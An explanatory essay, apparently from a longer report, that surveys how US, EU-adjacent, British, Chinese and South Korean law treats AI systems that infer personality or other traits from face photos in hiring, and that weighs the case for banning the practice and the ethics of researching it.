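*Zellmer* probably helps vendors of trait scores less than it seems to. The test is whether a scan could identify a person, regardless of whether the company uses it that way. Kachur and colleagues' face embeddings could identify people, even though the team used them to predict personality. Facebook won partly because nobody refuted its product manager's statement that face signatures could not be reverse-engineered and were never stored. A vendor that kept its embeddings would struggle to make the same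 case, since Mai and colleagues rebuilt recognisable faces from such embeddings. A vendor that deleted each embedding immediately would have a better chance, because the judges left open whether creating and almost instantly deleting a scan counts as collecting it.

BIPA restricts the face scan but mostly doesn't cover the trait scores that a company derives from it. The law covers information derived from an identifier only if someone uses that information to identify a person, and five personality scores normally aren't used that way.

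*Zellmer* doesn't settle the matter in Illinois, because the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, isn't usually the leading authority on an Illinois statute (Goldman, *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* (2024)). Federal judges in Illinois have reached different results. In a case against Samsung, one required data "capable of recognizing an individual's identity, not simply an individual's feature" (quoted in Lewis Brisbois, *Illinois Federal Judge Delivers Another Win For BIPA Defendants*). Another allowed a suit over AI cameras that track truck drivers' behaviour to proceed, because the company had not shown that its face scans weren't identifiers (Mealey's, *Class BIPA Case Over Truck Driver Monitoring Products Survives Dismissal Motion* (2024)).

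The case closest to trait inference is *Deyerler v. HireVue, Inc.* (N.D. Ill. 2024). Six job applicants alleged that HireVue had collected their facial geometry while assessing qualities that included personality. Judge Jeremy Daniel held that this allegation was enough for the claim to survive at that early stage. HireVue said that only one of the six had gone through its AI assessment, but the judge couldn't consider that evidence when deciding whether they had stated a claim.

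He made that ruling four months before *Zellmer*, but he also rejected a later motion to dismiss. Two months later, in January 2026, the three remaining applicants dropped the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026). No court decided whether the software had scanned their faces or whether such a scan could identify them.

The Seventh Circuit has not settled the question either, because it upheld Samsung's win in 2026 for a different reason. Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data* (2026) explains that Samsung supplied the phones and software, but the plaintiffs had not shown that it controlled the face data. A vendor whose software runs entirely on an employer's computers might use the same defence, but the defence wouldn't help the employer.

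In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit revived a suit against Gunnar Optiks, whose website scanned shoppers' faces so that they could try on glasses virtually. The company relied on an exclusion for health care and did not dispute that facial geometry is a biometric identifier, according to Quarles' *Seventh Circuit Narrows BIPA Healthcare Exemption*. Another company could still dispute that point, but scoring faces in Illinois without a written release is a considerable risk.

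### Which hiring rules cover a face score?

Several states and New York City also regulate hiring software directly:

| Rule | What it mainly requires | Does a face-based personality score trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois video interview law | notice, an explanation and consent | yes for a recorded interview, no for a profile photo |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended from 2026 | notice, and no discriminatory effect | yes |
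| Maryland's consent rule | a signed waiver | only in an interview, and perhaps not even then |
| New York City's audit law | a yearly bias audit and notice | yes, if the score carries enough weight |
| California's civil rights rules | no discrimination, and four years of records | yes |
| California's privacy rules, from 2027 | notice and, in some cases, an opt-out | yes, if the score replaces human judgment |
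| Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024 | reasonable care against discrimination | yes, if the score is a substantial factor |

Under Illinois's video interview law, in force since 2020, an employer must explain how its AI works and what general types of characteristics it evaluates. The employer may not use AI to evaluate applicants who refuse consent. The law sets no penalty, so it would be a weak protection alone, but Judge Daniel held in *Deyerler* that it doesn't displace BIPA. A newer amendment to the state's Human Rights Act, in force since 1 January 2026, covers AI in recruitment, hiring and promotion generally, so an employer that scored LinkedIn portraits would have to tell applicants that it was using AI.

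Maryland requires employers to get a signed waiver before using a "facial recognition service" to create a template of an applicant's face during an interview, but this rule may not cover trait inference. A face embedding closely resembles such a template. But the law defines the service as technology used for recognising or persistently tracking people, so a vendor that only scores personality could argue that it doesn't provide such a service.

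New York City has enforced its law since July 2023. For a tool that produces scores, an independent auditor compares groups by sex, race and ethnicity using an impact ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{share of the group scoring above the overall median}}{\text{highest such share in any group}}$$

If 55% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants score above the median, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.80. The employer must publish the result, but the law sets no pass mark. It also doesn't require the audit to check whether people with high conscientiousness scores are conscientious. A program that scored applicants at random would do very well in this audit because the ratios would tend to be close to 1.

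The city's rules also make the law easy to avoid. They cover a score only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions from other evidence. An employer that gives equal weight to a face score and a CV can fall outside the law, even though it may reject many applicants because of the score.

California's civil rights rules, in force since October 2025, list the analysis of facial expressions in online interviews as an example of an automated decision system. The rules state that such analysis could discriminate, for instance against people with disabilities. Whether an employer tested its software for bias can count for or against the employer in a lawsuit.

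From 1 January 2027, separate rules from the state's privacy agency will let applicants opt out of some decisions made without meaningful human involvement. An employer won't have to let applicants opt out of hiring decisions if it uses the software only to assess ability to do the job, and if the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. It is unusual for an employer's duties to depend partly on whether its software works. An employer would have difficulty showing that photo scores work for this purpose when they account for less than 1% of the variation in pay.

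California lawmakers have also passed AB 1883, a bill that would bar employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer workers' emotional states. *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work* (Santiago, 2026) reports that the bill was awaiting the governor's signature on 2 October 2026. Like the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work, it covers passing feelings, so it probably would not apply to most personality scores.

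Colorado's law is the least settled. As passed in 2024, it would require companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in hiring, lending and other important decisions, tell people about the AI, and let them appeal a bad result. Lawmakers postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026, and negotiations over a narrower replacement continued into 2026, so the 2024 text is not a reliable guide to Colorado employers' current duties.

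### What discrimination law misses

Most of these hiring rules build on older law. Title VII of the federal Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It covers both deliberate discrimination and "disparate impact", in which a neutral-looking test disadvantages one group. Suppose an employer uses face scores to select applicants, inviting 200 of 1,000 white applicants and 150 of 1,000 Black applicants. The Black applicants' rate is 75% of the white applicants' rate, below the four-fifths (80%) threshold that federal agencies have traditionally used as a warning sign. The employer would then have to show that the score is job-related and necessary for the business.

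That would be hard with scores that correlate as weakly with personality as those in the LinkedIn study. But applicants may have to bring disparate impact cases without the government's help, because in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give them low priority.

An employer also can't simply fix the gap afterwards, because a 1991 amendment forbids employers to adjust the results of employment-related tests by race or sex, or to use different cut-offs for different groups. The amendment appears to prohibit equalising the groups' average scores, so Guenzel and colleagues' assurance that a firm can program its software for equal outcomes is too simple. A vendor could remove an input that causes the gap, as HireVue did with faces, or train a different model. But it isn't settled how far a vendor may go in designing a model around group results.

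Disability law gives some individuals a stronger claim. The Americans with Disabilities Act restricts tests that screen out a person because of a disability, so an applicant whose facial paralysis lowered their score would not need statistics about a whole group to challenge the test. The Act also bars medical examinations before a job offer. In 2005 the Seventh Circuit held that a personality questionnaire designed partly to reveal mental disorders was such an examination. If a vendor sold neuroticism scores as a sign of depression, its test could also count as a medical examination.

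None of this helps the white man in Guenzel and colleagues' example, who is rejected in favor of another white man because of his face. Title VII claims depend on comparing groups, and he can't say that his group was treated worse than another, so in most of the country his rejection is legal. He might have a case in the District of Columbia, where the Human Rights Act covers personal appearance, including bodily characteristics.

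### The FTC's two positions

The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices nationwide. In its 2023 policy statement, it defined biometric information more broadly than BIPA does, including photographs of identifiable people as well as embeddings. It also described technologies said to determine personality traits. It warned companies not to make unsupported claims about accuracy or collect biometric information secretly, and told them to assess foreseeable harms before using biometric technology.

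A vendor that advertises 90% accuracy at reading personality is an obvious target for the commission if its scores barely correlate with questionnaire results. But in the statement, the commission only explains how it would apply existing law. The statement doesn't give the people being scored a right to sue, and the commission has to choose to bring a case.

In July 2026 the commission proposed another policy statement, warning that companies may break the law by designing AI chatbots to avoid discriminatory outputs (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). As an example, it suggested that Colorado's AI law might expose a company to federal liability. One regulator could then want a vendor to reduce bias while another treats the correction as deceptive.

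The proposal concerns chatbots, and its reasoning would not apply well to face scores. If a model rates Black applicants lower because the human raters it learned from did, removing that bias makes the score more truthful.

### What Congress has proposed

Efforts to stop AI from inferring emotions or mental states have come mainly from U.S. states. Eliot (2026), in *Lawmakers Aiming To Prohibit AI From Detecting Human Emotions Or Mental States*, attributes them to "California and other states" and names no federal bill.

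The federal text closest to this subject is a Senate bill, the *Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act of 2025* (MIND Act), printed in the Congressional Record (2025). It concerns neural data "and other related data", including facial expressions, that companies could use to shape people's behaviour and emotional states. The bill would have the FTC study the subject and recommend rules, but it would not forbid companies to infer anything.

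Eliot objects to outright bans because a chatbot can hardly process the sentence "I feel frustrated" without detecting frustration. He wants lawmakers to restrict what companies do with the result instead, for example in advertising. This is a good argument about chatbots, but it doesn't apply well to face scoring, because a personality score isn't a by-product of another useful task and a company can easily avoid producing one.

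Two other federal bills would cover face scores in hiring, though neither mentions faces. The No Robot Bosses Act would stop employers from relying predominantly on automated systems for decisions about workers, and would let applicants opt out of automated processing. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would let people sue over algorithmic discrimination. As of 3 August 2026, both bills had been introduced but had not advanced further, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026).

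In September 2026 Pramila Jayapal and four other Democrats reintroduced a bill to bar federal agencies from using face recognition and other biometric surveillance (IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026)). Earlier versions defined face recognition broadly enough to include inferring emotions from a face. If the new version does too, it could cover some software that border agencies have tested, but not necessarily software that predicts traits.

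Congress could also weaken existing protections by passing a federal law that pre-empts, or overrides, state laws. In July 2025 the Senate removed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a tax and spending bill (Biometric Update's *States push ahead on AI regulation as Congress falters*). That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them.

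Rozen (2026) reports in *US House lawmakers release draft bill to regulate AI* that a draft House bill from June 2026 would block state laws aimed at the development of AI models but let states regulate how people use AI. The two lawmakers who released the draft introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Steptoe says that act would pre-empt only state rules about catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Neither bill seems to threaten the hiring rules.

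Privacy bills may be a greater threat to BIPA. In April 2026, House Republicans introduced two that would replace state privacy laws with a single federal standard, according to Lennett's *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). If such a standard displaced BIPA and gave people no right to sue, Illinois residents would lose the remedy that has made companies take face scans seriously.

### Britain, China and South Korea

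Britain kept the GDPR's main rules after leaving the EU but has no equivalent of the AI Act's bans, so an app that guesses users' politics from selfies is not automatically illegal there. The app would normally need users' explicit consent because it would be processing special category data.

Britain has also relaxed its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 keeps the strict limits mainly for decisions based on special category data. An employer may now let software reject applicants based on other data if it has a legal basis for using that data, tells applicants about the decision, and lets them comment, contest it and get a human to intervene. Ordinary personality scores probably fall under these looser rules, unlike in the EU, where the employer would usually need explicit consent. The Equality Act 2010 still covers scores that disadvantage a protected group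 without good reason, but like Title VII it does little to protect individuals within a group.

China has a specific law on facial recognition, the Measures for the Security Management of the Application of Facial Recognition Technology, which took effect on 1 June 2025. Using the technology requires a specific purpose, sufficient necessity and an assessment of the effects on people. A company that relies on consent must get separate consent for the face data and let people withdraw it. A company that stores the face data of 100,000 or more people must register with the authorities.

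But the Measures define face recognition as technology that identifies individuals, so they may not cover software that only predicts traits. They also exempt research and algorithm training. A 2023 draft included an article restricting the analysis of ethnicity, religion or health with face recognition, but the final text omits it. Even the draft made exceptions for national and public security, so it would not have stopped police from using a camera said to recognise Uyghurs.

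China's general privacy law, the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, treats biometric data as sensitive whether or not a company uses it to identify anyone. It also lets people refuse fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. These protections are more useful against companies than against the state, which has broad powers to process data for its official duties.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, doesn't ban any kind of trait inference. It classifies AI as "high-impact" when it is used for hiring and other evaluations that seriously affect people's rights, or to analyze biometric data in criminal investigations. Providers of such systems must manage risks, explain results as far as technically possible and ensure human oversight. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government has said it won't impose fines for at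 least the first year.

South Korea's privacy law lets people refuse fully automated decisions that seriously affect their rights. The country's older Fair Hiring Procedure Act may be the most relevant law. It bars employers with at least 30 workers from asking applicants for information about their looks, height or weight that the job doesn't require. Lawmakers wrote it with application forms rather than AI in mind, and employers can still ask for a photo to verify an applicant's identity. An employer that ran the photo through personality software would be using the applicant's looks, but it could argue that it had never asked for information about them.

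## Should the practice be banned, and should researchers study it?

An employer that scores applicants' personalities from their photos may break rules on consent, notice or discrimination, but no general law in Europe or the United States bans the practice outright. Stark and Hutson, who called it "physiognomic artificial intelligence", want lawmakers to abolish it. They point out that American lawmakers have acted against paid character reading before. Georgia lets its counties forbid phrenology, the reading of character from the skull, as a paid service, and the city of Azusa, California, bans practising it for a fee.

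### The case for abolition

Stark and Hutson's definition covers software that infers people's character, future prospects, body composition or "protected class status", meaning membership of a group, such as a race or gender, that discrimination law protects. The definition applies to inferences from voices, gait and heart rate as well as from faces.

They want society to reject all such software as unjust in principle, so they also reject the usual safeguards, such as consent and human review. They argue that if companies went back to measuring skulls with calipers, nobody would think having a supervisor check the measurements was enough.

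Stark and Hutson propose three legal routes to a ban. One is consumer protection law, under which legislatures could declare the practice unfair and deceptive in itself. To call a practice unfair, the Federal Trade Commission must show that it causes substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. The commission once considered whether a practice was immoral, but dropped that test in 1980. Stark and Hutson expect that without a flat rule, regulators will face a "battle of physiognomic substantiation", in which they have to disprove every vendor's claims one at a time.

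States could also prohibit the practice by amending biometric privacy laws like the one in Illinois, which already forbids companies to sell face scans. Lawmakers could also ban it in places open to the public, such as hotels, restaurants and theatres, so that they couldn't use it to decide whom to let in.

Consumer law looks the most useful, partly because some states let individuals sue under it. A rule about public places would not protect someone who applies for a job online. Biometric laws do not fit the practice well because they mostly concern identifying people, as Stark and Hutson acknowledge.

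They also answer people who think better data will fix the software, arguing that judging character reliably from appearance is "epistemologically impossible" and that collecting the data would mean more surveillance. They tell those who worry about innovation that some innovation is worth stifling, and that phrenology was profitable too. The reply about innovation is good. The reply about data goes too far, as does their statement that these systems are "no better at prediction than random number generators or hand-coded scoring". Kachur and colleagues' predictions are weak but better than chance.

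The remaining objection is that the software could correct interviewers' prejudices or help disabled people. Stark and Hutson write that "physiognomic AI is to debiasing as guns are to disarming", and note that phrenologists also thought they were making the courts fairer. Their warning is fair for hiring software, but they dismiss accessibility in a single sentence. A phone infers gender and age when it tells a blind user that a man of about sixty is at the door, and it is hard to see whom this harms.

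### What a broad ban would catch

Stark and Hutson's definition seems to cover age checks, because they infer a characteristic that discrimination law often protects. It also seems to cover software that helps doctors recognise genetic conditions that affect the face, such as Down syndrome. In a footnote, Stark and Hutson accept that they group seemingly benign technologies with harmful ones, and reply that many common technologies rely on physiognomic principles. That may justify examining all of these technologies closely, but doctors still wouldn't know which software would be illegal.

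A law could distinguish age and Down syndrome from personality because a birth certificate or a genetic test can settle whether the software was right, and the causes are well understood. An 18-year-old whose age is estimated at 15 can show an identity card. Researchers have proposed genetic, social and evolutionary explanations for character, but Goldenfein (2019) observes in *The Profiling Potential of Computer Vision and the Challenge of Computational Empiricism* that no stable and accepted theory has ever emerged.

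A tool can still do harm even if its answers can be checked. Software that helps a doctor diagnose a child could also help an insurer avoid covering that child. Many people would therefore rather regulate how a technology is used than ban it.

### Four places to draw the line

The EU's ban on biometric categorisation is defined by the traits being inferred, and it leaves out personality. In 2021 the EU's data protection authorities asked for a wider ban, covering ethnicity, gender, politics, sexual orientation and any other ground on which discrimination is prohibited. This might have included age checks, but it would still have allowed personality scores, because discrimination law doesn't cover traits such as being disorganised.

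A legislature could add personality to the list, but vendors might then call their scores "engagement" or "cultural fit" instead. Horiuchi's *Governing Mental-State Inference* (2026) offers a good answer, which is to look at what a score is used as evidence of and ignore its label.

Horiuchi also warns against tying a rule to one source of data. In his example, an employer receives a score indicating that an applicant is emotionally unstable. The law may treat the score differently depending on whether it came from brain signals or the applicant's old posts, though the applicant is in the same position either way. The same concern applies to a rule that covers only faces. Horiuchi cites a study in which GPT models estimated people's Big Five traits from their Facebook posts, with an average correlation of 0.29. That is slightly better than the 0.243 Kachur and colleagues got from photos,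 so an employer who had to stop scoring faces could switch to posts without losing accuracy.

A ban could be defined by purpose. In 2020, members of Washington State's House of Representatives proposed banning AI profiling in public places and in important decisions, including those about jobs, loans, housing and criminal justice. Such a rule would cover personality scores in hiring without listing every trait. It would not cover a person who scores a neighbour out of curiosity, and it probably would not cover a dating app that ranks possible partners by their faces.

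The Washington bill was also too broad. It defined profiling as analysing someone's "external or internal characteristics" to determine, among other things, their employability. A typing test marked by a computer could fit that description.

A rule requiring consent would let people submit their own photographs to an app that claims to read character. *When AI Looks Into Your Face, It Spits Out Dangerous Nonsense*, from the McGill Office for Science and Society, describes one such use. Based on a selfie, the app described the writer as a bear and a steady guardian, with a jawline that showed long-term commitment, and suggested a likeness to Dwight Eisenhower. Allowing this seems tolerable as long as the app's owner doesn't pass the results on.

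It would also allow an employer to score every applicant who ticks a box. Horiuchi, drawing on UNESCO's 2025 recommendation on neurotechnology, thinks a right to refuse is worth little if people have no equivalent alternative.

Regulators could require vendors to prove that their scores are accurate, much as drug companies must prove that a medicine works. This would probably keep today's face-based personality scores out of hiring. But it would also allow an accurate detector of sexual orientation, which could endanger gay men in hostile countries.

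Validity is also hard to establish. A vendor could show that its scores match strangers' impressions and present that as proof. Even a test against job performance can mislead. If managers give the best projects to employees with high "leadership" scores, those employees will do better and the scores will look accurate. Seppälä and Hirvonen similarly argue that people often fail to recognize "social pseudotechnologies" as pseudotechnologies because these influence how people act and think.

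Each line lets through something important, so it makes sense to combine them. Horiuchi does this with seven yes-or-no questions that sort permitted systems into three levels of duties. He reserves a presumptive ban for the worst cases, such as certain combinations of covert or coerced inference, sensitive attributes and serious decisions. He describes the scheme as a way of classifying systems, and nobody has tested whether it would reduce harm.

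A simpler rule for faces could forbid anyone making a decision about a person to use character, politics, sexual orientation or criminality inferred from that person's face, even if the inference is accurate and the person agreed. Age checks and medical diagnosis would stay legal for their own purposes. The rule would not stop private snooping, which is very hard to police.

### Too inaccurate or too accurate?

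People who want a ban often say both that the software doesn't work and that it is a grave threat to privacy. These claims seem to contradict each other, because software that can't detect private traits can't reveal them.

Considering who uses the software resolves part of the contradiction, because a persecutor can choose to act on only the highest scores. In an example from Wang and Kosinski's author note, their classifier ranks 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, using five dating-site photos of each. Only 47 of the top 100 are gay, but nine of the top ten are.

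The evidence is much weaker for personality, and claims about accuracy can themselves do harm. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025) criticises the belief that AI can infer "everything from everything". People who accept this belief may conclude that it is pointless to give sensitive data special protection, since any data could reveal the same information. Engelmann and Nissenbaum say the belief overlooks "conceptual overfitting", in which developers force a complex idea to fit data that barely represent it. Treating a portrait as a measurement of conscientiousness seems a good example.

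Wang and Kosinski doubt that any law can fully protect privacy, and conclude that the safety of gay people depends on human rights and tolerance instead. This is close to the resignation that Engelmann and Nissenbaum describe. Tolerance would help, but people who live under intolerant governments need protection in the meantime.

A ban that rests on only one of the two complaints is fragile. If lawmakers forbid face scores because they don't work, a vendor with a better model can ask for the ban to be lifted. If they forbid them because they expose secrets, a vendor can reply that its scores are too rough to expose anything. The main arguments depend on accuracy to different degrees:

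| Argument for a ban | If scores are mostly wrong | If scores are mostly right |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors mislead their customers | strong | fails |
| People lose jobs or freedom through errors | strong | weaker |
| Software reveals what people keep private | weaker | strong |
| People can't realistically refuse | strong | strong |
| Officials gain a pretext to act against someone | strong | strong |

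The argument about refusal matters most in hiring. Employers may already give personality questionnaires, but a person who fills one in knows about it and decides what to say. A face score would take that decision away even if it were perfectly accurate. Guenzel and colleagues also object to rejecting people for features they can't change, and better accuracy wouldn't answer that objection.

### Does publishing warn people or help the wrong ones?

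Stark and Hutson aim their legal proposals mainly at deployment, but they also say that physiognomic claims should be "anathema" to any computer science researcher. Kosinski defends his research by saying that it exposes a threat that already exists. In his 2021 paper on political orientation, he again says he wanted to study existing threats rather than develop new tools.

There is some evidence that such warnings can work. Wang and Kosinski note that a 2013 paper by Kosinski showed that Facebook "Likes" reveal intimate traits, and that Facebook stopped making Likes public within weeks. The timing is suggestive but doesn't prove that the paper was the reason. Their evidence that governments and companies already read intimate traits from faces is weaker. It includes a patent and a news article about Faception, a company that has never publicly shown that its software works.

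Critics worry that such papers give others a method to copy. Wang and Kosinski's online repository contains their anonymised data and the code for analysing it, and Leuner carried out a similar study for a master's thesis. The risk seems real but limited, because the method combines a publicly available neural network with textbook statistics, and someone able to run the code could probably have written it.

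Credibility is the more serious problem, because a warning about how well software works is easily mistaken for an advertisement. Wang and Kosinski compare their classifier's accuracy with that of mammograms, and write that the physiognomists' main claim "is supported by modern science". They mean that faces contain some information about character, and they call physiognomy itself unscientific and racist. But a vendor could print the mammogram comparison and the quotation in a brochure.

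The critics have less evidence that research papers create the market for these classifiers. The McGill Office for Science and Society blames "fatally flawed research" for the return of physiognomy, but Faception was selling its classifiers before Wang and Kosinski's study appeared.

Some research can't be justified as a warning. In 2020, Safra and colleagues used machine learning to rate the trustworthiness of faces in old paintings, and concluded that trustworthiness had risen as societies developed. *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?* (2022) argues that the evidence is weak and the assumptions flawed, and asks reviewers, publishers and funders to be more critical of such work. That request is reasonable, since software that misjudges people in centuries-old portraits is not a threat the public needs to be warned about.

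### A disclaimer that changed between drafts

Guenzel and colleagues disclaim the use of their own measure, but their undated abstract *AI Prediction of Labor Outcomes* says the Photo Big 5 could be "widely adopted in firm hiring and promotions processes" and mentions no ethical concerns. The abstract seems to be for an earlier version of the project, with records from one MBA programme rather than several.

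In the abstract of their March 2025 draft, Guenzel and colleagues still call the measure suitable for wide adoption in hiring, but add that using it this way "raises ethical concerns". Ten pages later, they write that nobody should take the research as advocacy for screening applicants, which is hard to reconcile with calling the measure suitable for hiring. In the 2026 version, they removed the sentence about suitability and describe the measure's "growing use in industry screening" as a concern.

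The revision is an improvement, but the early wording had already spread. In February 2025 the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted the abstract by Guenzel and colleagues, with both the recommendation and the caveat, and the blogger "was impressed". The study was also a useful endorsement of the Kachur team's algorithm, which the team had let the researchers use.

Kosinski and Guenzel present similar findings very differently, but neither researcher's attitude controls what an employer does with the work. Wang and Kosinski say they were "terrified" by their results. Guenzel told Knowledge at Wharton that the team was excited about studying personality at scale, though he added that society should be careful with traits people can't easily change.

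A ban on all research would still be a mistake, because much of the best evidence against these systems comes from people who tested them. Leuner's tests on blurred photos showed how little of the signal depends on facial detail. Without such tests, regulators would have to rely on vendors' own figures. Researchers can also do this work with less risk. Leuner published only aggregate results and did not name the sources of the photos, while Datta and colleagues ran their main tests on artificial faces. Training a better personality model and releasing it publicly is much harder to justify, even with a request that people not use it for anything important.
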